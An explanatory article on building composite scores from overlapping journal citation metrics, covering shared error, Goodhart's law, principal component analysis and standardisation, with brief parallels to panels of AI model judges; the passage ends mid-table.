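# Combining imperfect indicators into a composite score, and whether the result resists gaming

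## Indicators, composite scores and gaming

A composite score uses a fixed rule to combine several imperfect measurements of the same thing into one number. League tables of universities, hospitals and countries often use composites because no single measurement is good enough to rely on alone. People who build composites tend to hope that the errors in the separate indicators will partly cancel, and that the combined figure will be harder to inflate than a single indicator. These hopes depend on different conditions, so a score can fulfil one without the other. Academic journals are a good test case because several organisations publish competing citation metrics for them, researchers have averaged those metrics into composites, and some journals have manipulated their citations.

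### Three ratings of a restaurant

Suppose a traveller wants to know how good the cooking is at a restaurant she has never visited. The quality of the cooking is the construct, which is what she wants to know but cannot measure directly. She can look up the restaurant's average rating on two review websites and a newspaper critic's mark. Each figure is an indicator, a measurable quantity that she uses as imperfect evidence about the construct. An indicator's error is the gap between it and the mark the cooking deserves.

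Say the cooking deserves 7 out of 10. The websites show 8 and 7.5, and the critic, who came on a bad night, gave 5.5. The errors are +1, +0.5 and −1.5, so the simplest composite, the average, is exactly 7. Errors rarely cancel exactly, but when three errors are independent and have the same typical size, the typical error of the average is about 58 per cent of a single indicator's (one divided by the square root of three).

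Now suppose the diners and the critic all add a point for the sea view. All three figures are a point too high, so their average is too, and asking a fourth person who likes the sea would not correct it. This is shared error, which pushes several indicators in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it.

Correlation describes how closely two indicators move together over many cases, here restaurants. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two rise together along a straight line, and at 0 they have no straight-line relationship. A high correlation is the usual sign of redundancy, which means that the indicators carry much the same information. If the two websites correlate at 0.9, it may be because both follow the cooking closely, because the same people post on both, or because both sets of reviewers reward the view, and the coefficient alone is not enough to tell which.

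The restaurant's owner can game the score, which means raising it without a matching improvement in the construct. If he buys fifty glowing reviews on one website, he raises only one of the three indicators, which is single-indicator manipulation. Offering a free dessert to anyone who posts five stars on both websites is common manipulation, because one action raises two indicators.

### Seven journal metrics

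For journals, the construct is quality, and the indicators come from citations, which are entries in one paper's reference list that point to another paper. The citation data come from Clarivate's Web of Science, Elsevier's Scopus, and Google Scholar, which gathers references from the open web. *Evaluating Journal Quality* (Mingers and Yang, 2016) reports that Web of Science covers around 12,000 journals and Scopus covers 20,000. It also reports that Google Scholar finds two to five times as many citations for a given work, including many duplicates and many citations from outside research.

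The Journal Impact Factor is the oldest and best known of the seven metrics. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines the 2025 figure as the number of citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. One small journal's profile from Clarivate (2026) lists 14 citations and 58 citable items, which gives an impact factor of 0.2 after rounding. The numerator includes citations to editorials and letters, although the denominator excludes those items. The Immediacy Index is a similar ratio for a single year, based on citations made in 2025 to articles published in 2025.

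CiteScore is Elsevier's counterpart to the impact factor. It takes the peer-reviewed documents a journal published over four years, counts the citations they received in those same years, and divides that count by the number of documents.

SNIP (source-normalised impact per paper) corrects for large differences between fields in how much authors cite. It divides a journal's citations per paper over three years by the citation potential of the journal's field. In the original version, as Mingers and Yang describe it, the analyst finds the papers that cite the journal, takes the average number of references in them to other papers in Scopus, and compares that average with the median for all journals. A journal with 3 citations per paper in a field with 1.5 times the usual potential scores 3 / 1.5 = 2, the same as a journal with 1.2 citations per paper in a field with 0.6 times the usual potential.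 The current version uses a harmonic mean and omits the comparison with the median.

Eigenfactor and SCImago Journal Rank (SJR) give more weight to citations from prestigious journals. Because a journal's prestige depends in turn on which journals cite it, both use a repeated calculation, much as Google's PageRank does for web pages. Every journal starts with some prestige and passes it to the journals it cites, and the process repeats until the figures settle. Eigenfactor is a total for the whole journal, so journals that publish more papers tend to score higher. SJR divides by the number of articles, and its current version also takes account of how closely related the citing journal is to the cited one.

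The journal h-index is the largest number h such that h of the journal's papers have at least h citations each. For example, a journal has an h-index of 40 if it has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each, but not 41 papers with at least 41 each. Google's version, h5, counts only papers from the past five years.

| Metric | Database | Papers whose citations count | Citations from the journal to itself |
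|---|---|---|---|
| Journal Impact Factor | Web of Science | Previous two years | Included; Clarivate also shows a figure without them |
| Immediacy Index | Web of Science | Same year | Included |
| Eigenfactor | Web of Science | Previous five years | Removed |
| CiteScore | Scopus | Four years, up to and including the current one | Included |
| SNIP | Scopus | Previous three years | Included |
| SJR | Scopus | Previous three years | Included, up to a third of the journal's references |
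| h5 | Google Scholar | Past five years | Included |

Sources disagree about whether SJR corrects for field. *Journal metrics*, a library guide from Australian Catholic University, describes it as normalised by subject, while Mingers and Yang class it as not normalised. The highest values Mingers and Yang list for two fields suggest that it partly corrects for field. The top impact factor was 36.5 in cell biology and 7.8 in management, a ratio of about 4.7. The ratio was about 1.5 for SJR and about 1.3 for SNIP, which is designed to remove differences between fields. One journal from each of two fields is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to treat SJR as equivalent to the impact factor.

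The seven metrics use different formulas, but all draw on citation data. Bradshaw and Brook (2016), in *How to Rank Journals*, note that the impact factor's rivals all rest to some degree on such data, and that a journal's reputation among researchers, its effect on policy and the quality of its articles need not match its citations. Authors cite a paper because it is a convenient summary, because everyone else cites it, or because they disagree with it. All seven metrics share the errors that come from this gap between citations and quality, so averaging them cannot remove those errors. Averaging can help with errors that differ between metrics. For example, a journal that Scopus indexes badly may do fine in Web of Science, and a slow-moving field suffers more from a two-year window than from a five-year one.

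In Mingers and Yang's sample of business and management journals, the impact factor correlated at 0.85 with SNIP and at 0.81 with SJR, even though the three metrics are calculated quite differently and draw on two databases. One would expect correlations this high if all three metrics followed quality closely, but also if they followed citation habits closely and quality only loosely.

### Goodhart's law

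In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Both wordings cover several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They use "regulator" to mean whoever selects or acts on the basis of a metric, and they describe a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only the metric.

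Regressional Goodhart occurs even when nobody games the metric. In the simple model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the cases with the highest metric also selects for high noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with the same spread, a journal whose metric is two points above average has an expected quality only one point above. The noise in an impact factor can be large. If one paper in the small journal above had drawn an extra 100 citations in 2025, the journal's impact factor would have been 114/58, or 2.0 instead of 0.2, even though the other 57 papers were no better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, but the chooser should expect its quality to be somewhat lower than its score suggests.

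Extremal Goodhart appears when selection reaches values where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is stronger than the gauge can withstand. Among journals that publish ordinary research, a higher impact factor may well indicate better papers. But a library that buys strictly from the top of the list will end up with many journals that publish only review articles, which attract citations because citing a review is easier than citing the original papers. The relationship seen among ordinary journals does not hold for these. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate.

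In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. For example, a research council might notice that the best journals in its country have a high Immediacy Index and order every journal to publish the year's papers by March. This would raise the index without making the papers any better. Clarivate's *Journal Immediacy Index* points out that papers published very late in the year have almost no time to collect citations before it ends. Nobody would have cheated or misread the data, since the correlation between the index and quality was real until the council acted on it.

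Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different aims. An editor who wants a higher impact factor can press authors to cite the journal's recent articles, and two editors can agree to have their journals cite each other, which is called citation stacking. Clarivate withheld four journals' impact factors for citation stacking in 2025, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who had a conflicting goal all along from agents who acquired one when the regulator attached a reward to the metric. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a perhaps apocryphal bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Journals mostly fit the second case, because few editors would care about the impact factor if universities and funders did not.

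Gaming, in the sense defined for the restaurant, is chiefly the adversarial variant, and it often works through the same causal gaps as the research council's order. How much damage it does is a separate question. In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2019) represents each working practice as a direction in a plane, with one axis for the proxy (the thing measured) and one for the goal. His examples of proxies include the impact factor. The cosine of the angle between the axes is the amount the goal gains from a unit of effort aimed wholly at the proxy. At 60 degrees the gain is a half, so even a competitor who cares only about the proxy does some good. At 90 degrees it is zero, and at wider angles the effort does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from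 a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. A long tail, in which enormous gaps are rare but not negligible, favours the strong version. Citation counts are notoriously skewed, which does not prove that the gap between citations and quality also has a long tail, but it would be rash to assume a short one.

### Accuracy and resistance to gaming

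When nobody is gaming it, a composite can be more accurate than its parts, to the extent that the indicators' errors are independent. Bradshaw and Brook offer some evidence for this. They averaged journals' ranks on five metrics and compared the result with the opinions of 188 ecologists, who sorted 25 journals into classes from "elite" downwards without consulting any metric. The two rankings correlated between 0.68 and 0.84. That is decent agreement, but ecologists have known their journals' impact factors for years, so their opinions are not a wholly independent check.

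That result doesn't show whether the composite is harder to game. Resistance to gaming depends on what actions a manipulator can take, how much money or effort each requires, and how many indicators each affects. Data collected without manipulation contain almost no information about any of this. For example, three restaurant review websites could have independent errors, making their average rating very accurate, while one agency sells cheap fake reviews on all three.

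An indicator that adds almost nothing to a composite when nobody is gaming the metrics may be one of the few that gaming doesn't change. Bradshaw and Brook kept the impact factor, the Immediacy Index, SNIP, SJR and h5 in their composite, and dropped Eigenfactor largely because it was redundant. Correlations among Eigenfactor, the impact factor and a closely related metric ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. Dropping it was reasonable on grounds of accuracy, but Eigenfactor is the only one of the seven metrics that removes a journal's citations to itself. If an editor persuades authors to cite the journal's articles from the year before, the impact factor, CiteScore and SNIP all rise, SJR rises until it reaches its cap, and h5 may rise if some papers are just below the threshold. Eigenfactor doesn't change, and neither does the Immediacy Index, which counts only citations to papers published in the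 same year.

Braganza remarks that a measure stays free of corrupting pressure as long as it plays only a minor part in competition. An obscure indicator can therefore look trustworthy in past data because nobody had a reason to game it, and including it in a composite that people care about gives them one. Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that multiple metrics follow "similar dynamics" to a single one, which is a fair warning against assuming that composites are exempt. But they analyse only a single metric, so how much harder a composite is to game remains open and will differ from one composite to another.

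Answering that question means following the construction in order. The builder chooses the indicators, measures how much they overlap, puts them on one scale, usually as z-scores or ranks, and averages them. The builder then chooses weights and a combining rule, and tests how much the ranking depends on those choices. Only then can anyone calculate how hard it would be for a manipulator to raise the score by a given amount, and compare the result with what has happened to real composites. AI safety benchmarks, the standard tests of whether AI models behave safely, overlap in much the same way as journal metrics, so the same steps apply, though the protections that work for journals may not.

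## Choosing indicators and measuring their overlap

Whether an extra indicator improves a composite depends on how it relates to the construct and how far its errors differ from those of the indicators already in it. Databases publish dozens of ready-made journal metrics, and adding one to an average takes seconds, so a composite can easily include indicators that don't improve it.

### Indicators that reflect a construct and indicators that make it up

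Several thermometers in one room all respond to the same temperature. Statisticians call such indicators reflective, because the construct causes the readings. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* traces the idea to classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. With several indicators, the equation for indicator i is

y_i = λ_i η + ε_i

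where η is the construct, λ_i is how strongly the indicator responds to it, and ε_i is the error. Reflective indicators ought to overlap, since they all respond to η. Taking away one thermometer out of five makes the average slightly less reliable, but it is still a measure of temperature.

Formative indicators together make up the construct. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* compares the reflective and formative models using health questionnaires, including the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A broken leg can worsen someone's health by limiting their mobility without making them anxious, so there is little reason to expect the five answers to correlate strongly. Dropping mobility because it correlated weakly with the other answers would change what the score measures.

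*Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) distinguishes two models in which indicators make up the construct. In a causal-indicator model, the construct is a weighted sum of its listed causes plus a term for unlisted causes. In a composite model, the construct is exactly the weighted sum of its indicators, so changing the indicators or the weights changes its meaning. The terminology is awkward because almost every composite score is a weighted sum, including the average of five thermometer readings. That average doesn't fit the composite model, because the room has a temperature whether or not anyone averages the readings.

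*Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators* quotes a thought experiment that the methodologists Kenneth Bollen and Adamantios Diamantopoulos proposed for deciding which model applies. One imagines a change in the indicator and asks whether the construct would change as a result. If a mother starts using drugs, her child is exposed to more risk, so substance use is a formative indicator of risk. If one unusually popular paper raises a journal's impact factor, the journal's other papers are no better, so the impact factor is best treated as reflective.

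The size of a journal is harder to classify. Eigenfactor and the h-index both tend to rise with the number of papers a journal publishes. This is a source of error if the score is meant to tell readers how good a typical article is. But if funders will use the score to judge how much a journal contributes to its field, output is part of what it should measure, and an indicator of output belongs in the composite even if it correlates weakly with the other indicators. Correlations can't settle this, so the builder has to decide what the score is for before calculating them.

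### The error left after averaging

Suppose k reflective indicators share one scale, and each reading is the true value plus an error. Each error has variance s² (the average squared error, if errors average zero). The errors of any two indicators have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρs².

The error of the average is the sum of the k errors divided by k. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here there are k variances of s², and k(k − 1) covariances of ρs², counting each pair in both orders. Dividing a sum by k divides its variance by k², so the error variance of the average is

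[ks² + k(k − 1)ρs²] / k² = s²[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

With five indicators, this is 0.20s² when the errors are independent, 0.60s² when ρ is 0.5, and 0.84s² when ρ is 0.8.

| Number of indicators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s² | 1.00s² | 1.00s² |
| 2 | 0.50s² | 0.75s² | 0.90s² |
| 5 | 0.20s² | 0.60s² | 0.84s² |
| 10 | 0.10s² | 0.55s² | 0.82s² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50s² | 0.80s² |

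The formula can also be written as ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/k. Adding indicators shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρs². This remaining variance comes from shared error, like the extra point that every reviewer gave the restaurant for its sea view. Dividing s² by the variance of the average gives k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], the number of independent indicators that would do equally well. This number approaches 1/ρ as k grows. At ρ = 0.8 the limit is 1.25, so even a thousand indicators do no better than 1.25 independent ones.

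*Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between language models, gives the same derivation and points out that the correlations need not all be equal, since ρ can stand for the average correlation over all pairs. The result is not new. In *Limits for the precision and value of information from dependent sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out bounds on what dependent sources can provide and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

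Measuring ρ requires knowing the truth for at least a sample of cases. Nobody has such a sample for journals, but researchers have one for panels of AI models that grade text, because people have already labelled the test items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge, for 1,000 items, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators served as the truth. The errors of two models correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges and five of them equivalent to 1.96. Adding more similar models could not have raised the figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

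Choosing indicators from different makers doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies and were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. A panel of eleven that included weaker models was equivalent to 3.83, but its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three strong models.

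The eleven did worse because the formula is for indicators that are all equally accurate. If one indicator has an error variance of 1 and another has 4, and their errors are independent, the average has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the better indicator by itself. Independent errors are therefore not enough reason to include an indicator in a simple average.

### Correlated indicators and correlated errors

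A correlation matrix, the usual table for checking overlap, contains the correlation of every indicator with every other. These are correlations between indicators, and ρ is a correlation between errors. If the true value varies between journals with variance t², and errors are unrelated to the true value, the correlation between two indicators is

r = (t² + ρs²) / (t² + s²)

A high r can come from a large t², which means that the indicators follow the truth closely, or from a large ρ.

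Five metrics, each scaled to have a variance of 1, could all correlate with each other at 0.85 whether they measure quality well or poorly. Mingers and Yang found that correlation between the impact factor and SNIP. If quality accounts for 0.85 of the variance in each metric and the remaining 0.15 is independent error, the average of the five correlates with quality at 0.98. If quality accounts for only 0.25 and the other 0.75 is error that correlates at 0.8 between metrics, each pair still correlates at 0.85 (0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75). But the average then correlates with quality at 0.53, hardly better than the 0.50 of a single metric. Both cases produce the same correlation matrix, so no analysis of the matrix can distinguish them.

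Comparing a composite with its own components doesn't show whether it measures quality either. *Toward the consolidation of a multi-metric-based journal ranking and categorization system* (2023) combines six journal metrics into one index for computer science and reports that the index correlates highly with the other indicators. Any average of overlapping metrics will correlate highly with those metrics. In the example above, the average correlates at 0.94 with each of the five metrics, whether quality accounts for most of their variance or for a quarter of it.

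### Evidence from outside the set

Indicators can agree because they all measure the same thing correctly or because they share the same errors, and only evidence that does not depend on the same metrics can show which. The largest such source for journals is the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment in which panels of academics grade research from 1* to 4*. *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?* (2022) compared the provisional grades of 96,031 articles with the average citation impact of the journals that published them. The correlations were positive in every REF subject area, although in four areas the margin of error included zero. Because articles within a journal vary a good deal, the correlation is probably higher for whole journals than for single articles.

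But REF panels may be influenced by where an article appeared. *Judging a book by its cover* (2023) examines how much of the "research quality" in the REF is really journal prestige. If assessors are generous to articles in famous journals, their grades share an error with citation metrics and are only partly independent evidence. The paper found a positive correlation between citation metrics and the estimated chance of a 4* grade in physics, and almost none between the impact factor and that chance in mathematics. The mathematics result is weak evidence against the impact factor, because most of the journals had impact factors of around 1 or 2, which left little variation to detect. Prestige may also affect which articles the panels see. Mingers and Yang report that business schools used a ranked list of journals to choose what to submit in 2014, even though the business panel had repeatedly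 denied using such lists.

Checks on research methods depend less on prestige. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, a study of the behavioural and brain sciences, proposes measures such as the accuracy of reported statistics and whether findings replicate, but concedes that these too are only proxies for quality. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* reviews several earlier comparisons of impact factors with checks on methods. In social and personality psychology, the journals with the highest impact factors tended to publish studies with smaller samples and lower statistical power. In a set of clinical trials, a journal's impact factor did not significantly predict how many of ten quality criteria a trial met.

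Citation metrics generally agree with expert grades, but often not with methodological checks. Prestige may inflate the grades, but the checks cover sample size and blinding, which are only part of quality and which a good theoretical paper doesn't have. A cautious conclusion is that citation metrics contain some information about quality, but probably less than their agreement with each other suggests.

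### Principal component analysis

A correlation matrix becomes hard to read when there are more than a handful of indicators. With 39 indicators, it contains 741 pairs. Principal component analysis condenses the matrix into a few patterns.

1. Rescale every indicator to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, or replace its values with ranks.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of indicators.
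3. Find the weighted sum of the indicators that has the largest possible variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component.
4. Among weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first component, find the one with the largest variance. Carry on in the same way until there are as many components as indicators.
5. Divide each component's variance by the number of indicators to get its share of the total.

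In the language of linear algebra, the weights are the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix and the variances are its eigenvalues.

The impact factor, SNIP and SJR are a small example of overlapping indicators. In Mingers and Yang's data, the impact factor correlates at 0.853 with SNIP and at 0.806 with SJR, and SNIP and SJR correlate at 0.807. The first principal component gives the three metrics weights of 0.58, 0.58 and 0.57, so it is practically a simple average. It accounts for 2.64 of the total variance of 3, or 88 per cent. The second component contrasts SJR with the other two metrics and accounts for 7 per cent. The third contrasts the impact factor with SNIP and accounts for the remaining 5 per cent.

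The first component is whatever the indicators have most in common, which may be quality, prestige or the habit of citing reviews, so the 88 per cent cannot be read as the proportion of these metrics that is due to quality. When the true answers are known, the same method can measure overlap in errors directly. Kohli divided the number of judges, 9, by the largest eigenvalue of their error correlation matrix, 4.17, and got 2.16 effective judges, almost the same as the 2.18 from the formula.

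### Two studies of journal metrics

*A principal component analysis of 39 scientific impact measures* (Bollen, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2009) ranked roughly 7,000 journals on 23 measures based on citations and 16 based on usage. The usage measures came from logs of 346 million actions by people using scholarly websites. Many of the measures describe a journal's position in a network of journals linked by citations or by readers moving from one journal to another. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between every pair of measures and dropped two that had no significant correlation with any other: the citation half-life, which concerns the age of citations, and a usage version of the impact factor.

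Among the 37 remaining measures, the first component explained 66.1 per cent of the variance. The next three explained 17.3, 9.2 and 4.8 per cent, for a total of 97.4 per cent. Bollen and colleagues then rotated the first two components, a standard adjustment that makes them easier to interpret without changing the variance they explain together. One resulting axis mostly separates usage measures from citation measures, and they speculate that it distinguishes rapid signs of impact from delayed ones. The other separates popularity, meaning the rate of citation, from prestige, which depends on where a journal sits in the network. SJR's designers meant it to measure prestige, but it fell close to the impact factor on the popularity side, and the two correlated at 0.85.

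The researchers concluded that scientific impact has several dimensions and that the impact factor lies at its periphery. When the 39 measures were ranked by average correlation with all the others, a usage measure came first, the impact factor 34th and SJR 38th. But this ranking depends heavily on which measures were included. With the usage impact factor left out, the usage measures correlated with each other at 0.93 on average, against 0.65 for the citation measures, so most usage measures had their averages raised by others that were nearly identical. Had the researchers included only three usage measures, the centre of the map might well have been elsewhere. They interpret the 0.93 as a sign of greater reliability, possibly because usage data are so plentiful. That could be right, but all the usage measures come from the same logs, and any peculiarity of those logs would also make them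 agree.

Mingers and Yang studied business and management journals using 2013 figures. They had h-indexes for 1,279 journals, but only 426 had an impact factor. Some of the overlap is expected. The two-year and five-year impact factors correlate at 0.92, as do SNIP and the citations-per-paper figure used to calculate it. The Immediacy Index had the lowest correlations, between 0.35 and 0.60, and they left it out of their component analysis because business papers collect citations slowly.

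Mingers and Yang plot the components without giving variance shares, but the shares can be calculated from the correlations. For the impact factor, the Immediacy Index, Eigenfactor, the h-index, SNIP and SJR, the first component accounts for about 72 per cent of the variance. In their own analysis, the first component barely distinguishes between the metrics. The second separates metrics that divide by the number of papers from those that don't, and the second and third together clearly separate metrics that give weight to prestige from those that ignore it. The second component therefore corresponds to size, and whether size should count depends on what the score is for.

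Some journals ranked very differently on two metrics even when the metrics were highly correlated. *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, which published 12 papers that year, ranked 1st on article influence (Eigenfactor adjusted for the number of papers) and 111th on the h-index. One should expect differences of roughly this size. If two metrics are normally distributed and correlate at 0.85, the typical gap between a journal's two scores is √(2 × 0.15), or 0.55 standard deviations. That is nearly 90 places in the middle of a list of 426 journals, where scores are close together.

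Overlap also varies from sample to sample. The composite for ecology journals left out Eigenfactor because of correlations of 0.83 and above, but among business journals Eigenfactor correlates with the impact factor at only 0.56. Part of the difference may be because Mingers and Yang used ordinary correlations on very skewed data, which lets a few huge journals strongly influence the result. Whatever the cause, a builder should calculate correlations for the journals the composite will rank, preferably using ranks as well as raw values.

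### Dropping, grouping and keeping near-duplicates

No correlation is high enough to justify dropping an indicator automatically. If an indicator is formative, its correlation with the others is largely irrelevant. For reflective indicators, a correlation above about 0.9 is a good reason to check how the two are constructed. If they count the same citations from the same database and differ only in the length of the window, as the two-year and five-year impact factors do, they probably share errors and one can be dropped. Kruasom warns against concluding from correlation alone that indicators are interchangeable, because a shared method of measurement can also make them correlate.

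Leaving near-duplicates in a simple average does more harm than people tend to assume. Suppose five indicators each have error variance s². Four have errors correlated at 0.9 with each other, and the fifth has an independent error. The average of all five has an error variance of 0.63s², because four-fifths of the weight goes to what is nearly one measurement. Keeping only one of the four and averaging it with the fifth reduces the variance to 0.50s². Averaging the four first, then averaging that result with the fifth, reduces it to 0.48s².

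Grouping is slightly more accurate than dropping, and the builder doesn't have to choose which indicator to keep. Dropping is simpler to explain, and here it is less accurate by only 0.02s². Both require knowing which indicators belong together. Component plots and cluster analysis can suggest groups, but shared data and shared methods are better grounds for them. Bollen and colleagues found that the citation and usage versions of betweenness, a measure of how often a journal lies on the shortest path between two others, correlated at about 0.75. Citation betweenness and the impact factor correlated at only 0.52, even though both are based on citations, so grouping purely by data source would have separated the two betweenness measures despite their higher correlation.

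The average correlation can also hide a cluster of indicators that agree unusually well. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even while the majority vote becomes less reliable. A builder should therefore check the whole correlation matrix for such clusters.

A low correlation with the other indicators is also not enough to decide whether to keep an indicator. It may be mostly noise, or it may be the only one without the error the others share, and outside evidence is again the way to find out. If there is none, the builder can calculate the composite with and without the indicator and publish both. A near-duplicate is also worth keeping if it is harder to manipulate than the indicator it resembles, as with Eigenfactor, which excludes a journal's citations to itself.

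## Putting indicators on one scale and averaging them

Indicators come in different units, and in a plain average the one with the largest numbers dominates. Take five invented journals.

| Journal | Impact factor | SNIP | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.4 | 60 |
| B | 5 | 1.6 | 40 |
| C | 4 | 1.2 | 50 |
| D | 3 | 0.8 | 30 |
| E | 2 | 1.0 | 20 |

Averaging the raw values in each row gives 22.5 for A, 15.5 for B, 18.4 for C, 11.3 for D and 7.7 for E. These averages follow the order of the h-indexes, even though B beats C on both of the other metrics. The h-indexes span 40 points and the SNIPs less than one, so SNIP has almost no effect on the average. Standardising deals with this by rescaling every indicator before averaging.

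### Z-scores and min-max scaling

A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a value lies above or below the mean of the list:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The five impact factors have a mean of 4, and their squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. These average 2, so the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. Journal A's z-score is therefore (6 − 4)/√2 = 1.41. SNIP has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.28, and the h-index has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 14.1.

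| Journal | Impact factor (z) | SNIP (z) | h-index (z) | Mean z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.18 |
| B | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| D | −0.71 | −1.41 | −0.71 | −0.94 |
| E | −1.41 | −0.71 | −1.41 | −1.18 |

B is now ahead of C. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when it calculates the standard deviation. Here that would multiply every z-score by 0.89, which wouldn't change the order.

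Min-max scaling instead gives the lowest value on the list 0 and the highest 1:

scaled value = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The impact factors become 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Rescaling the other two metrics the same way and averaging all three gives 0.92, 0.75, 0.58, 0.17 and 0.08 for journals A to E. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes min-max as a common method, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Readers find such a scale easier to understand than standard deviations.

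Builders who publish a score every year sometimes fix the minimum and maximum in advance so that scores are comparable from year to year. Setting a wide range has the same effect as giving the indicator a low weight, even if the builder describes the composite as unweighted. If the builder set the range for the impact factor at 0 to 10 instead of 2 to 6, A would score 0.6 and E 0.2. The gap between them would shrink from 1 to 0.4, and the impact factor would have only 40 per cent of its former influence on the average.

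With either method, an indicator must first be reversed if low values are good. For example, a composite that included the share of a journal's papers later retracted would have to change the sign of that indicator's z-scores.

### Ranks, percentiles and the Borda count

A simpler method ranks the journals on each indicator, with 1 for the highest value, and averages each journal's ranks. Tied journals usually each get the mean of the ranks they occupy.

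| Journal | Impact factor (rank) | SNIP (rank) | h-index (rank) | Mean rank | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 | 1 |

The last column shows the Borda count, a voting method in which the indicators serve as the voters. With n journals, an indicator's top-ranked journal gets n − 1 points, the second gets n − 2, and so on down to 0, and each journal's points are added up across the indicators. Since a journal's points from one indicator are always n minus its rank, the Borda count and the mean rank produce the same order.

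Ranks from lists of different lengths are not comparable, which is a common problem because databases cover different journals. In Mingers and Yang's business data, 426 journals had an impact factor and 1,279 had an h-index, so 100th place means something different on each list. Percentiles correct for length. One common formula is

percentile = 100 × (n − rank + 0.5) / n

which puts 100th place at about the 77th percentile of the shorter list and the 92nd of the longer one. This still isn't a perfect correction, because the journals that qualify for an impact factor are probably stronger than the rest. When every journal has every indicator, percentiles lead to the same order as ranks.

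Z-scores, min-max scaling and ranks all put the five journals in the order A to E, and each mean z-score is exactly (3 − mean rank)/1.41. This happens only because the invented values of each metric are evenly spaced, unlike those of real citation metrics.

### Skewed data and outliers

Citation figures are skewed, with a long tail on the high side, because most journals have modest figures and a few have enormous ones. Some metrics are much more skewed than others. *Introducing a bibliometric index based on factor analysis* (Valderrama, Jiménez-Contreras and colleagues, 2021) gives summary statistics on 16 metrics for 73 journals in library and information science, from which we can calculate where the lowest, middle and highest journals fall on each scale.

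| | Eigenfactor | SNIP |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest z-score | −0.68 | −1.59 |
| Median z-score | −0.44 | −0.14 |
| Highest z-score | 4.82 | 2.44 |
| Median on a 0 to 100 min-max scale | 4 | 36 |

The bottom half of the journals by Eigenfactor span only about a quarter of a standard deviation on that indicator. In an average of the two z-scores, SNIP would therefore account for nearly all the differences among those journals, while a very high Eigenfactor could raise a leading journal's score by more than any SNIP could.

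Z-scores and min-max scaling don't make a distribution less skewed, because they only shift and stretch it. The European Commission's *Step 4. Normalisation* (2023), a set of training slides, illustrates this with long-term unemployment rates, which had a skewness of 2.05 and a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 5.02. Standardising changed only the sign of the skewness, which became negative because the slides reverse the scale to make high scores good.

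To see how an outlier affects a composite, suppose journal C publishes thousands of papers a year and has an h-index of 150 instead of 50, with everything else as before. The mean h-index rises to 60 and the standard deviation to 46.9. C's z-score on that metric is now 1.92, and the other four journals' z-scores are squeezed between −0.85 and 0.

| Journal | Mean z-score | Mean min-max score | Mean rank | Mean z-score with C's h-index cut to 60 |
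|---|---|---|---|---|
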